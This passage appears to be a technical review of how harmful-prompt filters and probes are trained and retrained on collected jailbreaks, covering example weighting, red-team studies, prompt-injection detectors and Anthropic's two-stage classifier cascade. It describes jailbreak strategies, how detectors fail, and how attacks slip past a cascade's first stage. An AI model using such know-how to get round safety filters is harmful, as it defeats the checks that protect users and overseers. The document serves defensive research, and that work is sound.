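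Equal spread in all 4,096 directions is a pessimistic assumption. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) reports that two or three directions accounted for 99% of the variance in the embeddings of two image classifiers. Prompt embeddings need to represent much more than embeddings for a two-class image task, so they probably vary in more directions, though far from equally in all of them.

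Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) show in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* that this kind of overfitting affects the rarer class most. They simulated 10,000 examples with 4,000 features, 15% of them in the rare class, and fitted the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. It classified every training example correctly, but more than half of the rare class's training examples sat exactly at the edge of the gap, where the fitting had pushed them. The fitting doesn't have this effect on new examples, so many landed on the wrong side of the boundary.

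### When weights stop mattering

Changing the weights always changes a direction computed as a difference between means. It may stop changing the direction found by logistic regression if the training set is linearly separable, meaning that some w and b put every harmful example on one side of the boundary and every harmless one on the other.

On separable data there is no best w. Doubling both w and b leaves the boundary in place but moves every p closer to the correct answer, so the loss falls. Gradient descent, the standard search method, therefore keeps lengthening w for as long as it runs. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, without regularisation (a penalty on long w), the direction of w still approaches the maximum-margin direction. The boundary for that direction is as far as possible from the nearest examples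 on either side.

The weights drop out of this limit for a simple reason. Let s be the length of w and m_i the distance of example i from the boundary. Once s is large, the strength of the example's pull is close to

c_i · e^(−s·m_i) = e^(−s·(m_i − (log c_i)/s))

A weight of c_i thus has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by (log c_i)/s. For a weight of 27, that is 0.33 when s = 10 and 0.033 when s = 100. If a bypass with a weight of 27 is 1.2 from the boundary and an unweighted example is 1.0 from it, the bypass pulls 3.7 times as hard as the other example at s = 10, but less than a ten-millionth as hard at s = 100.

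The worked example reduces to three training points: a harmless prompt at (0, 0), an ordinary attack at (4, 0) and a bypass at (0, 2). The maximum-margin direction is (0.447, 0.894) for any positive weights, so upweighting the bypass does not change it. A difference between means would need a weight of 36 on each of the ten bypasses to reach the same direction, so logistic regression without any weights eventually favours the bypass even more than the last row of the table does. If the developer removes the bypass from the training set, the maximum-margin direction becomes (1, 0).

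Training approaches this limit slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the length of w grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps t, and that the distance between its direction and the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. If the length is 10 after a thousand steps, it takes about a million steps to reach 20. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates this result by saying that late training mostly lengthens w while its direction slowly rotates.

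Weights can speed up the rotation, though they do not change its limit or the 1/log t rate. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) derives a bound on the remaining distance that is tighter when the largest weights are on the examples that determine the final boundary. If the bypasses are among those examples, upweighting them may get the filter to the same direction sooner.

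Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed the same fading in neural networks, which the theorem for linear filters does not cover. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weight ratios between the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The ratio had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data it no longer had a clear relation to how many images the network labelled as dogs. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label. Among networks with the same weights but different random starting points, 78% agreed. (The first figure has an advantage, because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine networks.)

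Removing images from one class changed the predictions, and reweighting the remaining images did not undo the change. The networks evidently responded much more to which examples were in the training set than to how those examples were weighted. These experiments used small image networks and BERT, a language model from 2018, so they are out of date as a guide to current models, but the theory behind them does not depend on the model's age.

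The same problem can arise with squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between the score and a target value. If w can hit every target exactly, each example's loss is zero, and multiplying it by 27 changes nothing. Upweighting also has no effect in logistic regression with soft labels, where the target is a probability such as 0.95, if the filter can match every target.

### Why embeddings are so often separable

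If the embeddings have at least as many entries as there are training examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones. Requiring w·x_i = 1 for each harmful example and w·x_i = −1 for each harmless one gives n equations in d unknowns, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of entries. When d ≥ n, these equations have a solution unless some embeddings are exact linear combinations of others. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this argument. Ermellino and colleagues trained each of their classifiers on 500 examples, which a linear classifier can normally separate if the embeddings have 500 or more entries.

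Separation is common even when there are more examples than embedding entries. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) studies large data sets with normally distributed features. If the labels are assigned by coin flip, the data are almost certainly separable when the number of features exceeds half the number of examples, a result that goes back to Thomas Cover. If 90% of the random labels belong to one class, the ratio of features to examples needs to exceed only 0.255. With a 4,096-entry embedding, such data would almost certainly be separable for up to about 8,200 examples with balanced labels, or 16,000 with a 90:10 split.

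Those figures apply to labels that are unrelated to the embeddings. Real labels are related to them, and Candès and Sur proved that the ratio of embedding entries to examples required for separability falls towards zero as the relationship gets stronger. One of Lyu and colleagues' separable datasets had 6,377 film reviews, 2% of them in the rare class, and embeddings with 768 entries, or about eight reviews per entry.

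Probes can have far more entries than that if they combine several layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) calculated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how much computation a probe on all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B would take. Joining the layers gives an embedding with about 188,000 entries, enough by Cover's rule to separate about 377,000 examples with random labels.

Bypasses and hard negatives can therefore overlap in reality even when a filter separates all the ones in its training set. In the two-number example, the groups overlap so much that a large sample would not be separable, and the weights would still determine which group the filter misclassifies more often. With thousands of extra entries, the filter can use accidental differences between the training prompts to classify them all correctly, and the weights lose their influence. Byrd and Lipton got this result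 when they deliberately mislabeled 5% of their training images.

### Keeping the weights effective

A developer can make the example weights matter by stopping w from growing without limit. Ridge regularisation (an L2 penalty) adds λ‖w‖² to the loss, so w stops growing at some finite length s, where the penalty outweighs any further gain. A weight of c then still has an effect comparable to moving the example (log c)/s closer to the boundary. For a weight of 27, that distance is 0.66 if s is 5, but only 0.066 if s is 50.

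Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not limit the length of w, did not restore it. They objected that the effect of a weight then depends on λ, the strength of the penalty, which developers usually choose for other reasons. Two filters that give every bypass a weight of 27 can therefore have quite different directions, so anyone who reports the weight should also report the penalty.

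Early stopping also limits the length. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With each digit weighted in inverse proportion to its number of images, the network learned all four together by step 70. In a simplified mathematical version with squared loss, weighted and unweighted training ended at exactly the same point. The step counts measure how fast the network learned its training images, and faster learning does not guarantee better results on new ones.

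Many developers stop early anyway. Byrd and Lipton noted that people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, whereas its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle when the weights were extreme. So a filter made by briefly fine-tuning a language model will probably still reflect the weights. Linear probes take so little compute to train that a developer can easily train them for much longer, and then has to choose the stopping point and the weight together.

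The third option is to change the loss so that bypasses get a wider margin. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, put three adjustable numbers into the logistic loss of each class or group:

loss = c · log(1 + e^ι · e^(−Δ·y·f))

Here f is the score w·x + b, and y is 1 for harmful examples and −1 for harmless ones. c is an ordinary weight, ι is added to the exponent, and Δ multiplies the score. Kini and colleagues proved that on separable data, Δ affects the final direction but c and ι do not. Halving Δ for one group makes its examples need twice the score to reach the same loss, so the boundary ends up further from them.

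In the three-point example, halving Δ for the bypass changes the final direction from (0.447, 0.894) to (0.316, 0.949). The drawback is that at the start of training, when all scores are zero, a Δ of one half has the same effect on the search as a weight of one half, so the bypass initially has less influence on the filter. Kini and colleagues use ι to compensate, and in their tests on image collections, combining Δ and ι did better than ordinary weighting.

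Another possibility is a loss that falls more slowly as the score improves. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), weights keep more of their influence with polynomially tailed losses, which shrink like 1/(s·m)^α instead of e^(−s·m). Weighting an example by c then has the same effect as dividing its distance from the boundary by c^(1/α), however long w becomes. With α = 3, a weight of 27 is equivalent to cutting the distance to a third.

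All of these methods increase the influence of the bypass examples on the filter. None of them reduces the overlap between bypasses and hard negatives, and a penalty strong enough to preserve the effect of a large weight also preserves the harm that weight does to other groups.

### Choosing the weights

The simplest scheme gives every bypass the same fixed weight. A common rule makes this weight inversely proportional to the size of the group, so the 10 bypasses in the worked example would together count as much as the 90 ordinary attacks. Each bypass then has a weight of 9, and the filter catches 30% of bypasses. Zhao and Thrampoulidis prefer the square root of the inverse frequency, which would give a weight of 3 and a catch rate of only 5%. They wanted a network to learn all classes at the same speed. Neither rule accounts for the hard negatives.

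Stromberg and colleagues worked out the best factor for a whole rare class when the developer retrains only a linear layer on fixed embeddings, as with a probe. They assumed squared loss, normally distributed embeddings and fewer entries than examples. If π is the share of the rare class, r = (1 − π)/π and δ = d/n, the weight that equalises the error rates of the two classes is

r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

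With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the inverse-frequency rule gives r = 4, but the formula gives 7. If δ is greater than 2π, no weight is large enough, so a probe with 4,096 entries and 10% harmful examples would need more than 20,480 training examples, although fewer would do if the embeddings vary in only a few directions. The weight equalises the errors by bringing the offset b to zero. A filter's operator can do this more directly by moving the threshold, so the formula is less useful for deciding how much to upweight bypasses within the harmful class.

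A fixed factor also requires someone to identify the bypasses. The focal loss instead weights each example by how poorly the filter currently classifies it. It multiplies the logistic loss by (1 − p_correct)^γ, where p_correct is the probability that the filter gives to the example's label. With γ = 2, an example with p_correct = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.01, and one with p_correct = 0.1 gets 0.81, which is 81 times as much. The factor falls as the filter learns the example. But if someone has labelled a harmless prompt as harmful, the filter may never learn that label, and the prompt then keeps its large factor. The maximum-margin result also applies to the focal loss, because its tail is still exponential.

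In *Just Train Twice*, the developer trains a first filter briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples that the first got wrong. This is much like retraining on bypasses, except that the upweighted examples come from the existing training set and include harmless prompts that the first filter blocked. The first round has to stop early or use a strong penalty, because a filter that separates the training set makes no errors to upweight.

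In the worked example, upweighting the errors on both sides makes the filter block far fewer hard negatives but loses most of the improvement on bypasses. Suppose that the harmless training set consists of 90 ordinary prompts and 10 hard negatives, and that the hard negatives get the same weight as the bypasses. The two groups then push the direction opposite ways along the second axis. At a weight of 27, the direction is (0.936, 0.351), and the filter catches 18% of bypasses and blocks 10% of hard negatives, compared with 84% and 57% when only the bypasses were upweighted.

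Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. The developer sorts the examples into groups, and the method keeps shifting weight to whichever group currently has the highest average loss, in order to minimise the loss on the worst group. On separable data the loss on every group can approach zero, so again the method needs a penalty or early stopping to have much effect. Kini and colleagues combined group DRO with their adjusted loss for this kind of problem.

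When two groups overlap, protecting the worst group can greatly increase errors on a third group for little gain. Suppose we choose w and the threshold in the worked example to minimise the highest error rate among ordinary attacks, bypasses, ordinary harmless prompts and hard negatives. (Group DRO works with losses, so its solution would differ somewhat.) The best linear filter misses 33% of bypasses, blocks 33% of hard negatives and misses 33% of ordinary attacks. With the direction from the last row of the table and a threshold of 1.456, the filter would miss 34% of bypasses, block 34% of hard negatives and miss only 6% of ordinary attacks. The first filter's worst error rate is one percentage point lower, but it lets through five times as many ordinary attacks.

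Anthropic's method works at another level, because it weights the tokens within an exchange (a user's prompt together with the model's answer). The probe that Cunningham and colleagues trained gives a score at every token, so that it can stop an answer midway, but each training exchange has only one label. If an answer turns harmful halfway through, the ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless first half. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over the last 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z_t, then weight each token's logistic loss by

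weight_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_u/τ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens u that have a smoothed score. They set τ, which controls how evenly the weight is spread, to 1. In an exchange with three smoothed scores of −3, 0 and 3, the weights would be 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the token that comes closest to a false alarm, which makes sense because a single alarm stops the answer.

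Cunningham and colleagues tested the method on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from a Claude model. They set each probe to block 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained with neither smoothing nor token weights. Adding either one lowered the success rate, and adding both lowered it the most, to about 1.4% when the probe used every layer. The testers had not developed these attacks against the probe, so this was a fixed test set.

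The token weights in each exchange add up to one, so a bypass that the current probe misses gets no more total weight than an exchange it already handles well. The method also favours the tokens with the highest scores, which in a bypass may not be the ones carrying the harmful request. If all the scores are equally low, the method spreads the weight evenly over the whole exchange. A developer could combine token weighting with upweighting by multiplying each bypass's total weight by a further factor, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test this.

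## What retraining on collected bypasses has achieved

A developer can calculate how upweighting bypass examples changes the filter's output on existing examples, but finding out how often attackers will succeed against the retrained filter takes an experiment. Few published experiments seem to measure this, and most of them retrain a language-model classifier instead of a linear filter.

The cycle is the same for both. The developer collects prompts that bypass the current filter, confirms that they are harmful, removes near-duplicates and adds harmless prompts that resemble them. The developer then retrains the filter, resets its threshold and has attackers try again.

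### From raw bypasses to training examples

Bypasses come from hired red-teamers, automated attackers, and ordinary traffic when someone later notices a harmful answer. Labelling errors are more common among apparent bypasses than among all the prompts labelled harmful, because a filter lets most harmless prompts through and blocks most harmful ones. Suppose that red-teamers submit 1,000 prompts as harmful and that 50 of these are harmless. A filter that misses 5% of harmful prompts and passes 95% of harmless ones lets through about 48 of each. Mislabelled prompts therefore make up 5% of the submissions but half of the apparent bypasses. If the developer upweights all the apparent bypasses equally, the harmless prompts get as much total weight in retraining as the real bypasses.

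Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, ran into this problem when they built a filter for stories in which someone gets hurt. Their contractors could submit a passage if the filter had missed it and they believed it described an injury, but labellers found an injury in only 46% of the 1,492 handwritten passages that went into the training set. The team also had the language model GPT-3 paraphrase the handwritten passages, and kept the paraphrases that got past the filter. Labellers found an injury in only 21% of these, so automatically labelling them all as bypasses would have been wrong about four times in five.

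People also disagree more often about attack examples. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers disagreed about 0.4% of ordinary test passages and 10.2% of adversarial ones. The team wanted a cautious filter, so during training they counted "unsure" labels as injurious.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, discarded doubtful examples instead. They had crowd workers write sentences to fool a language model, and at least three other workers labelled each sentence without seeing the writer's label. If the three disagreed, two more labelled it, and the sentence stayed only if four of the five agreed. This removed 37% of the sentences, compared with 30% of those written without a model to fool. Attackers often write prompts close to the line between harmful and harmless, so a developer who discards every disputed prompt leaves the prompt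 filter with few examples of this kind.

Near-duplicate prompts give some templates more weight than the developer intended. If one attacker sends 200 versions of a template and another sends five of a different one, the first template counts 40 times as much in a class average. The developer can delete prompts whose embeddings are nearly identical, or cap the total weight of each template.

The new harmless examples should include hard negatives, which closely resemble harmful examples, or the retrained filter may learn to block a topic or a style. Labelling already produces some of these. For example, the passages that Ziegler and colleagues' contractors submitted as injurious but labellers judged harmless were hard negatives.

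Retraining also shifts the filter's scores, so the old threshold no longer gives the same false positive rate. The developer should reset the threshold using harmless prompts that were not in the training set, because a filter is often more accurate on its training examples than on new traffic.

### Holding out whole families and people

Suppose a developer has 1,000 bypasses, 100 from each of ten templates, and sets aside a random fifth for testing. Every template will almost certainly appear in both the training set and the test set, so a filter can do well by recognising the ten templates. If the developer instead sets aside all the bypasses from two templates, the test measures whether the filter detects a kind of attack it was not trained on.

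Red-teamers also have habits. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that their contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the better-trained filters. Members of the research team used the same software and found much clearer injuries that the filter missed, in part because they approached the task differently. A test set from the same contractors would not have shown this. Testing on attacks from red-teamers whose work was kept entirely out of training gives an idea of what a newcomer might find.

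Held-out attacks are still a fixed test set, so they can't replace a new attack on the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek never ran such an attack on their retrained spam filters.

### Doubling the work for a human attacker

Ziegler and colleagues attacked their filter again. The filter was a classifier with 304 million parameters. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and the filter had to block any addition that introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

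They ran three rounds of attack and retraining. The first round used the handwritten passages, and the second used the GPT-3 paraphrases. In the third, contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This round added 4,904 examples. Each time, the team removed one ordinary example for every new one it added, so all four versions of the classifier trained on 166,210 passages. Any difference between them therefore came from the kind of data and not the amount.

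The team then measured how long contractors took, on average, to find an injurious passage that the classifier missed. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Attacker | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Contractor with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining doubled the work needed to bypass the classifier but did not stop any of the contractors. A better tool cancelled most of that gain. Contractors who had it needed 26 minutes to bypass the retrained classifier, while those without it had needed 20 minutes to bypass the original.

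In a larger test, contractors used the tool against a randomly chosen version each day without knowing which one it was. Each successive version took longer to beat. Two of the versions did better than the original even though they had not yet trained on any tool-assisted passages, so part of the benefit carried over to a new method of attack. Passages that beat the final version beat the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that retraining fixed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

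The passages that got past the final classifier also seemed milder. In samples of ten per classifier, the worst passage to get past the original mentioned a missing hand, while the worst to get past the final one only implied that a character's father had died. But this comparison rests on one researcher's ratings, and the team members who attacked the final classifier themselves easily found worse passages.

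Accuracy on ordinary stories did not fall. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious continuations. Each also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones, which was acceptable because the language model could write another continuation, up to 100 times. A blocked prompt can't be replaced this way, because the user wants an answer to the prompt they sent. If the threshold had blocked only 1% of harmless passages, the contractors would presumably have needed much less time to find bypasses.

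Ziegler and colleagues ran one of the few studies that tried giving adversarial examples extra weight. They already included each injurious passage up to five times to balance the two classes. They then included the adversarial examples three to five times as often as before, so a single passage could appear up to 25 times. The effect on performance "seemed close to zero". They dropped the idea without collecting careful data on it, so this is weak evidence. Long training cannot have weakened the effect of the weights, because the classifier went through the data only once. A simpler explanation is that it already had enough adversarial examples, since they eventually made up 11% of the training set.

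The experiment is from 2022, and its timings are out of date. Attackers no longer have to do the rewriting by hand, as GPT-5's success against the high-stakes probe showed.

### Many variants of a few jailbreaks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how well a developer can block jailbreaks using only a handful of examples, where Ziegler and colleagues had needed thousands. They assumed that a few jailbreaks succeed, that someone notices afterwards, and that the developer wants to block the whole class of attack before others use it.

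The experiment used six known jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, gradual build-up over several turns, and rewriting by another language model. Each strategy had a standard form and a variant excluded from the defence's training, such as a different cipher. The training set, the test set for the standard forms and the test set for the variants each used a different 100 harmful requests.

Peng and colleagues used a language model to turn each observed jailbreak into many more, which they call proliferation. The model summarised each jailbreak's strategy and then wrote jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. For their best defence, they fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a language-model classifier with eight billion parameters, on 5,000 to 6,000 of these examples and an equal number of harmless prompts. They then moved the threshold so that the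 system refused as often as before.

After the defence had seen one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the standard forms and 93.6% on the unseen variants, averaged over three protected models. Refusals of ordinary chatbot queries rose only slightly. This may be partly because the harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test queries, and Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen those prompts.

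The unseen variants are a useful but mild test, because they all belong to strategies that were in the training data. Peng and colleagues also used a fixed set of attacks on the retrained guard instead of letting attackers adapt to it, and they left testing against attackers who know the method to future research.

Four other defences used the same examples. The one most like a concept-based prompt filter was a logistic regression on embeddings from a small text encoder, and it lost more of its effectiveness on unseen variants than the fine-tuned guard did. Peng and colleagues gave every harmless prompt five times the weight of a jailbreak when training it, which is the opposite of upweighting bypasses. Because this weighting applies to a whole class, it mainly moves the cut-off and makes the filter less likely to block any prompt.

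Peng and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to separating the effect of weight from that of variety. They generated fewer variants but kept the training set the same size by repeating examples. With no variants, the guard trained on roughly a thousand copies of one jailbreak per strategy, equivalent to giving that jailbreak a weight of a thousand. Attacks then succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over standard forms and unseen variants. When variants replaced the copies, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time. The jailbreaks had the same total weight in both cases, so the ninefold reduction in attack success came from variety.

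The quality of the variants seems to matter less than their number. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write them cut the attack success rate against the guard by around 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. Many variants did not preserve the original request. One was supposed to ask for a weapon made from household items but asked how to build an emergency warning signal. Peng and colleagues describe no step that removed such failures, so the guard probably learned to block some harmless requests written in a jailbreak's style. An operator might accept that if the style is an elaborate jailbreak template, but not if many ordinary users write that way.

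The approach's usefulness also depends on how much damage a jailbreak does before the developer reacts. Peng and colleagues note that it suits misuse that requires long interaction with the system, but is inadequate on its own if a single answer can cause serious harm. They tested GPT-4o and two small open models from 2023 and 2024, so their percentages are out of date.

### When adversarial data helps and when it hurts

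Examples that fool the current model cost more to collect than ordinary ones. Two studies directly compared the two kinds as training data, on tasks other than filtering.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions either with a model to fool or without one. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets, but did worse on a varied collection of tests from outside the training domain.

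Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round of collection was too few, so they ran 20, with 550 new examples in each. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph, and the workers wrote sentences for ten paragraphs. One group wrote without a model to fool, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. For the test, researchers wrote about 1,000 sentences on the same ten paragraphs without trying to fool any model.

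For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences produced the most accurate model. By the end, the model trained on the third group's sentences was the best. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, and it also did better than the one trained on the second group's sentences. Workers fooled the fixed model at about the same rate throughout, so they had little reason to try anything new. The retrained model became harder to fool, which led them to write more varied and complicated sentences. For a filter, this favours retraining between rounds of red-teaming over collecting all the bypasses in one campaign. The results also suggest that a developer with only a few hundred bypasses should not let them displace ordinary examples.

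However, the gain from twenty rounds on ten paragraphs was limited to those paragraphs. When Wallace and colleagues tried the three final models on two test sets about other texts, all had similar accuracy, no better than that of the model they had started from. A filter might likewise become much better at one family of attacks on one harmful subject and gain nothing elsewhere. If it follows the pattern that Kaushik and colleagues found, it could even get worse on prompts unlike those in its training set.

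### Attacking the retrained version

*DataSentinel*, by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), is a prompt injection detector that went through several rounds of attack and retraining and was then tested against a new attack. It prompts a language model to repeat a secret code and ignore the text that follows. If the text contains a planted instruction, the model tends to follow that instead, so the detector should block the text when the code is missing from the output. Liu, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the model to omit the code more often when the text contains a planted instruction and less often when the text is clean.

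Each round began with a gradient-guided search for a string that would stop the detector from flagging a planted instruction but still make the protected model follow it. The team then trained the detector on the results for 500 steps. Three rounds took about three hours on one GPU and cost 90 cents in rental fees. For comparison, the team fine-tuned a second detector for 3,000 steps on simple attacks not optimised against it.

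Liu and colleagues tested each detector by running a separate search against it. The attacker knew the weights of both models but not the secret code, and every planted instruction was to identify the sentiment of a text. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed for each task the protected model was supposed to do.

| Detector | Missed, average over six other tasks | Missed, sentiment analysis | Clean texts blocked |
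|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33% | 93% | 1–10% |
| Fine-tuned on simple attacks | 28% | 96% | 0–4% |
| Three rounds of attack and retraining | 2% | 87% | 0–1% |

On six of the seven tasks, training on optimised attacks made a large difference, while training on simple ones made very little. Training on optimised attacks also held up against a final attacker whose search differed from the one used in training. That attacker could rewrite the whole text and had to guess at the code.

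The exception is sentiment analysis, where the detector missed 87% of attacks. If the protected model is already judging sentiment, the attacker only needs text that makes the model answer wrongly, so DataSentinel has no injected instruction to detect. More rounds of the same training would probably not help.

Attackers may be able to exceed the 2%, since the search ran for only 50 steps. Nasr and colleagues later got stronger attacks past every detector they evaluated, even when they combined several detectors.

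Liu and colleagues also put an ordinary classifier through the same rounds, with less encouraging results for prompt filters. They fine-tuned a language model to label texts as clean or contaminated. On average, without the rounds, it blocked 72% of clean texts and missed 34% of attacks from an existing method. With them, it blocked 53% and missed 29%, which was better but still useless. Results from another classifier, which used text embeddings and did not go through the rounds, suggest a possible reason. Its clean training examples all came from one collection of news texts. It blocked none of the clean texts from that collection, but 73% of the clean posts in a hate-speech collection. It had apparently learned what the news texts looked like, and adding bypasses to its training set would not have corrected that.

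The training objective contains a weight that Liu and colleagues varied over a wide range. The detector minimises

−L_attack + β · L_clean

where L_attack and L_clean are the average losses for repeating the code when the text is contaminated or clean. A β of 0.1 gives attacks ten times the relative weight that they have at β = 1. Both error rates stayed low across a broad range and rose only at extremes such as β below 0.001 or above 1,000. (A small β should lead to more false positives, but the paper's text describes the reverse.) DataSentinel has no threshold to adjust, so β does part of that job. It applies to all attacks equally and therefore does not show what happens when a developer upweights only the bypasses.

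Repeating the same search for bypasses may not be enough to test a retrained filter, because the best attack on the new version can be very different. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained a new attacker for every defended model. They hardened the model itself rather than a filter, but the same test would suit a retrained filter equally well. The attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each success against its target. It succeeded nearly every time against undefended models.

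Shah and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to treat a disguised prompt like the plain version. One trains the model's activations just before the answer to match, and the other trains the answers to match. On GPT-OSS-20B, the ranking depended on the test. A fixed set of prompt injections succeeded 4.4% of the time against the version trained on answers and 29.6% against the one trained on activations. When each version faced its own adaptive attacker, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against the version trained on answers and 37.0% against the other. The two tests used different benchmarks, so the size of the change is uncertain, but a developer who ran only the fixed test would have chosen the version that did worse against adaptive attacks.

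On another model, Gemma-4-E4B, both methods reduced the success of fixed injection attacks to almost nothing, but neither withstood an attacker that adapted to it. The activation method did much better against jailbreaks, keeping the adaptive attacker's success close to zero on three of the five models. The same training method can therefore work against one kind of attack and fail against another on the same model.

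### The missing experiment on weights

No published experiment appears to have varied only the weight on bypass examples while fitting a concept direction, though one may exist. In the closest evidence, Ziegler and colleagues found informally that adding extra copies of bypass examples made no visible difference, and Peng and colleagues compared adding copies with adding variants. Both used language-model classifiers. A linear filter could respond differently because it can't learn a new representation of the prompt. It can only rotate its direction, which loses some precision.

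Training the filters for the missing experiment would take few resources, but attacking them would take many. A developer would use one set of bypasses with checked labels, one embedding and one set of harmless prompts, and fit a filter at each of several bypass weights, for example 1, 3, 9 and 27. Everything else would stay the same, including the penalty on long directions and the stopping point, because both affect how much the weight matters. For each filter, the developer would reset the threshold to block 1% of ordinary harmless prompts from a separate set, then measure how many hard negatives the filter blocks.

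Two controls would show whether upweighting itself is useful. The first is the unweighted filter with its threshold lowered until it blocks as many harmless prompts, including hard negatives, as the upweighted filter does. If it also catches as many attacks, the developer gains nothing from upweighting. The second control trains the filter on 27 checked variants of each bypass, each counted once, instead of counting the original 27 times, so the total weight is equal.

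The developer would then test every filter against attackers who had contributed nothing to its training data. Human red-teamers would get a randomly assigned version without knowing its weight, as Ziegler and colleagues' contractors did, and automated attackers would train separately against each version. All attackers would have the same query limit, and an attack would count as a success only if the prompt passed the filter and the answer was still harmful. The developer would also test each filter on whole attack families absent from its training data.

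Most of the expense comes from the number of attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the attack success rate from 20% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 900 independent attempts per filter. Attempts by one person tend to resemble each other, so more would be needed in practice. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors needed 26 minutes per success with the tool. At that pace, even the 180 successes expected at a 20% rate would take 78 hours of work for each weight. Automated attackers could make most of the attempts, and a smaller group of people could look for bypasses that the automated attackers missed.

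## What an attack costs when the filter is part of a larger system

In most of the tests described so far, attackers faced a single filter. Companies that run large chatbots usually combine a filter with other safeguards, such as a second classifier, a check on the answer, and a record of each account's activity. An attacker has to get past all of them, which takes hours, money and queries, and gets accounts closed.

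### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, protects Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous generation had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and neither used the other's input. Attackers got past it by disguising requests and answers so that neither looked harmful by itself, although one such disguise cut the model's accuracy on a science test by more than half. The new system scores the prompt and answer together as one exchange.

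Scoring every exchange with a large classifier is expensive, so the system works in two stages. A linear probe on the protected model's activations, trained with the token-weighted loss, scores each exchange while the model is writing its answer. If the score exceeds a low threshold, the system passes the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

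z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

and refuses if the result exceeds a second threshold.

Suppose the first threshold is −3 and the second is 0. An exchange with a probe score of −1 goes to the classifier. If the classifier gives it 4, the combined score is −0.55 + 1.8 = 1.25, and the system refuses. If an exchange has a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 and the system allows it, so a low classifier score can correct a false alarm from the probe. But if the probe score never rises above −3, the exchange doesn't reach the classifier, however high a score the classifier would have given it.

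The cascade misses every attack that its first stage fails to escalate, plus any that its second stage passes. If the first-stage probe fails to escalate 2% of harmful exchanges and the second stage passes 5% of the rest, the system misses 2% + 4.9% = 6.9%. Setting the first threshold low reduces the first stage's misses. This is practical because escalating a harmless exchange uses some computation but doesn't bother the user.

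Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The probe would be unusable if it refused everything it escalates. Some of the exchanges the full system would have refused may have been real attacks, so its false positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

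The compute savings follow from the escalation rate. Let one pass through the second classifier take 1 unit of compute. An earlier two-stage version used a small language model as its first stage, which took about a third of a unit, and escalated about 10% of traffic, so an exchange took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average. The probe uses almost no compute, which lowers the average to 0.055 units, about an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

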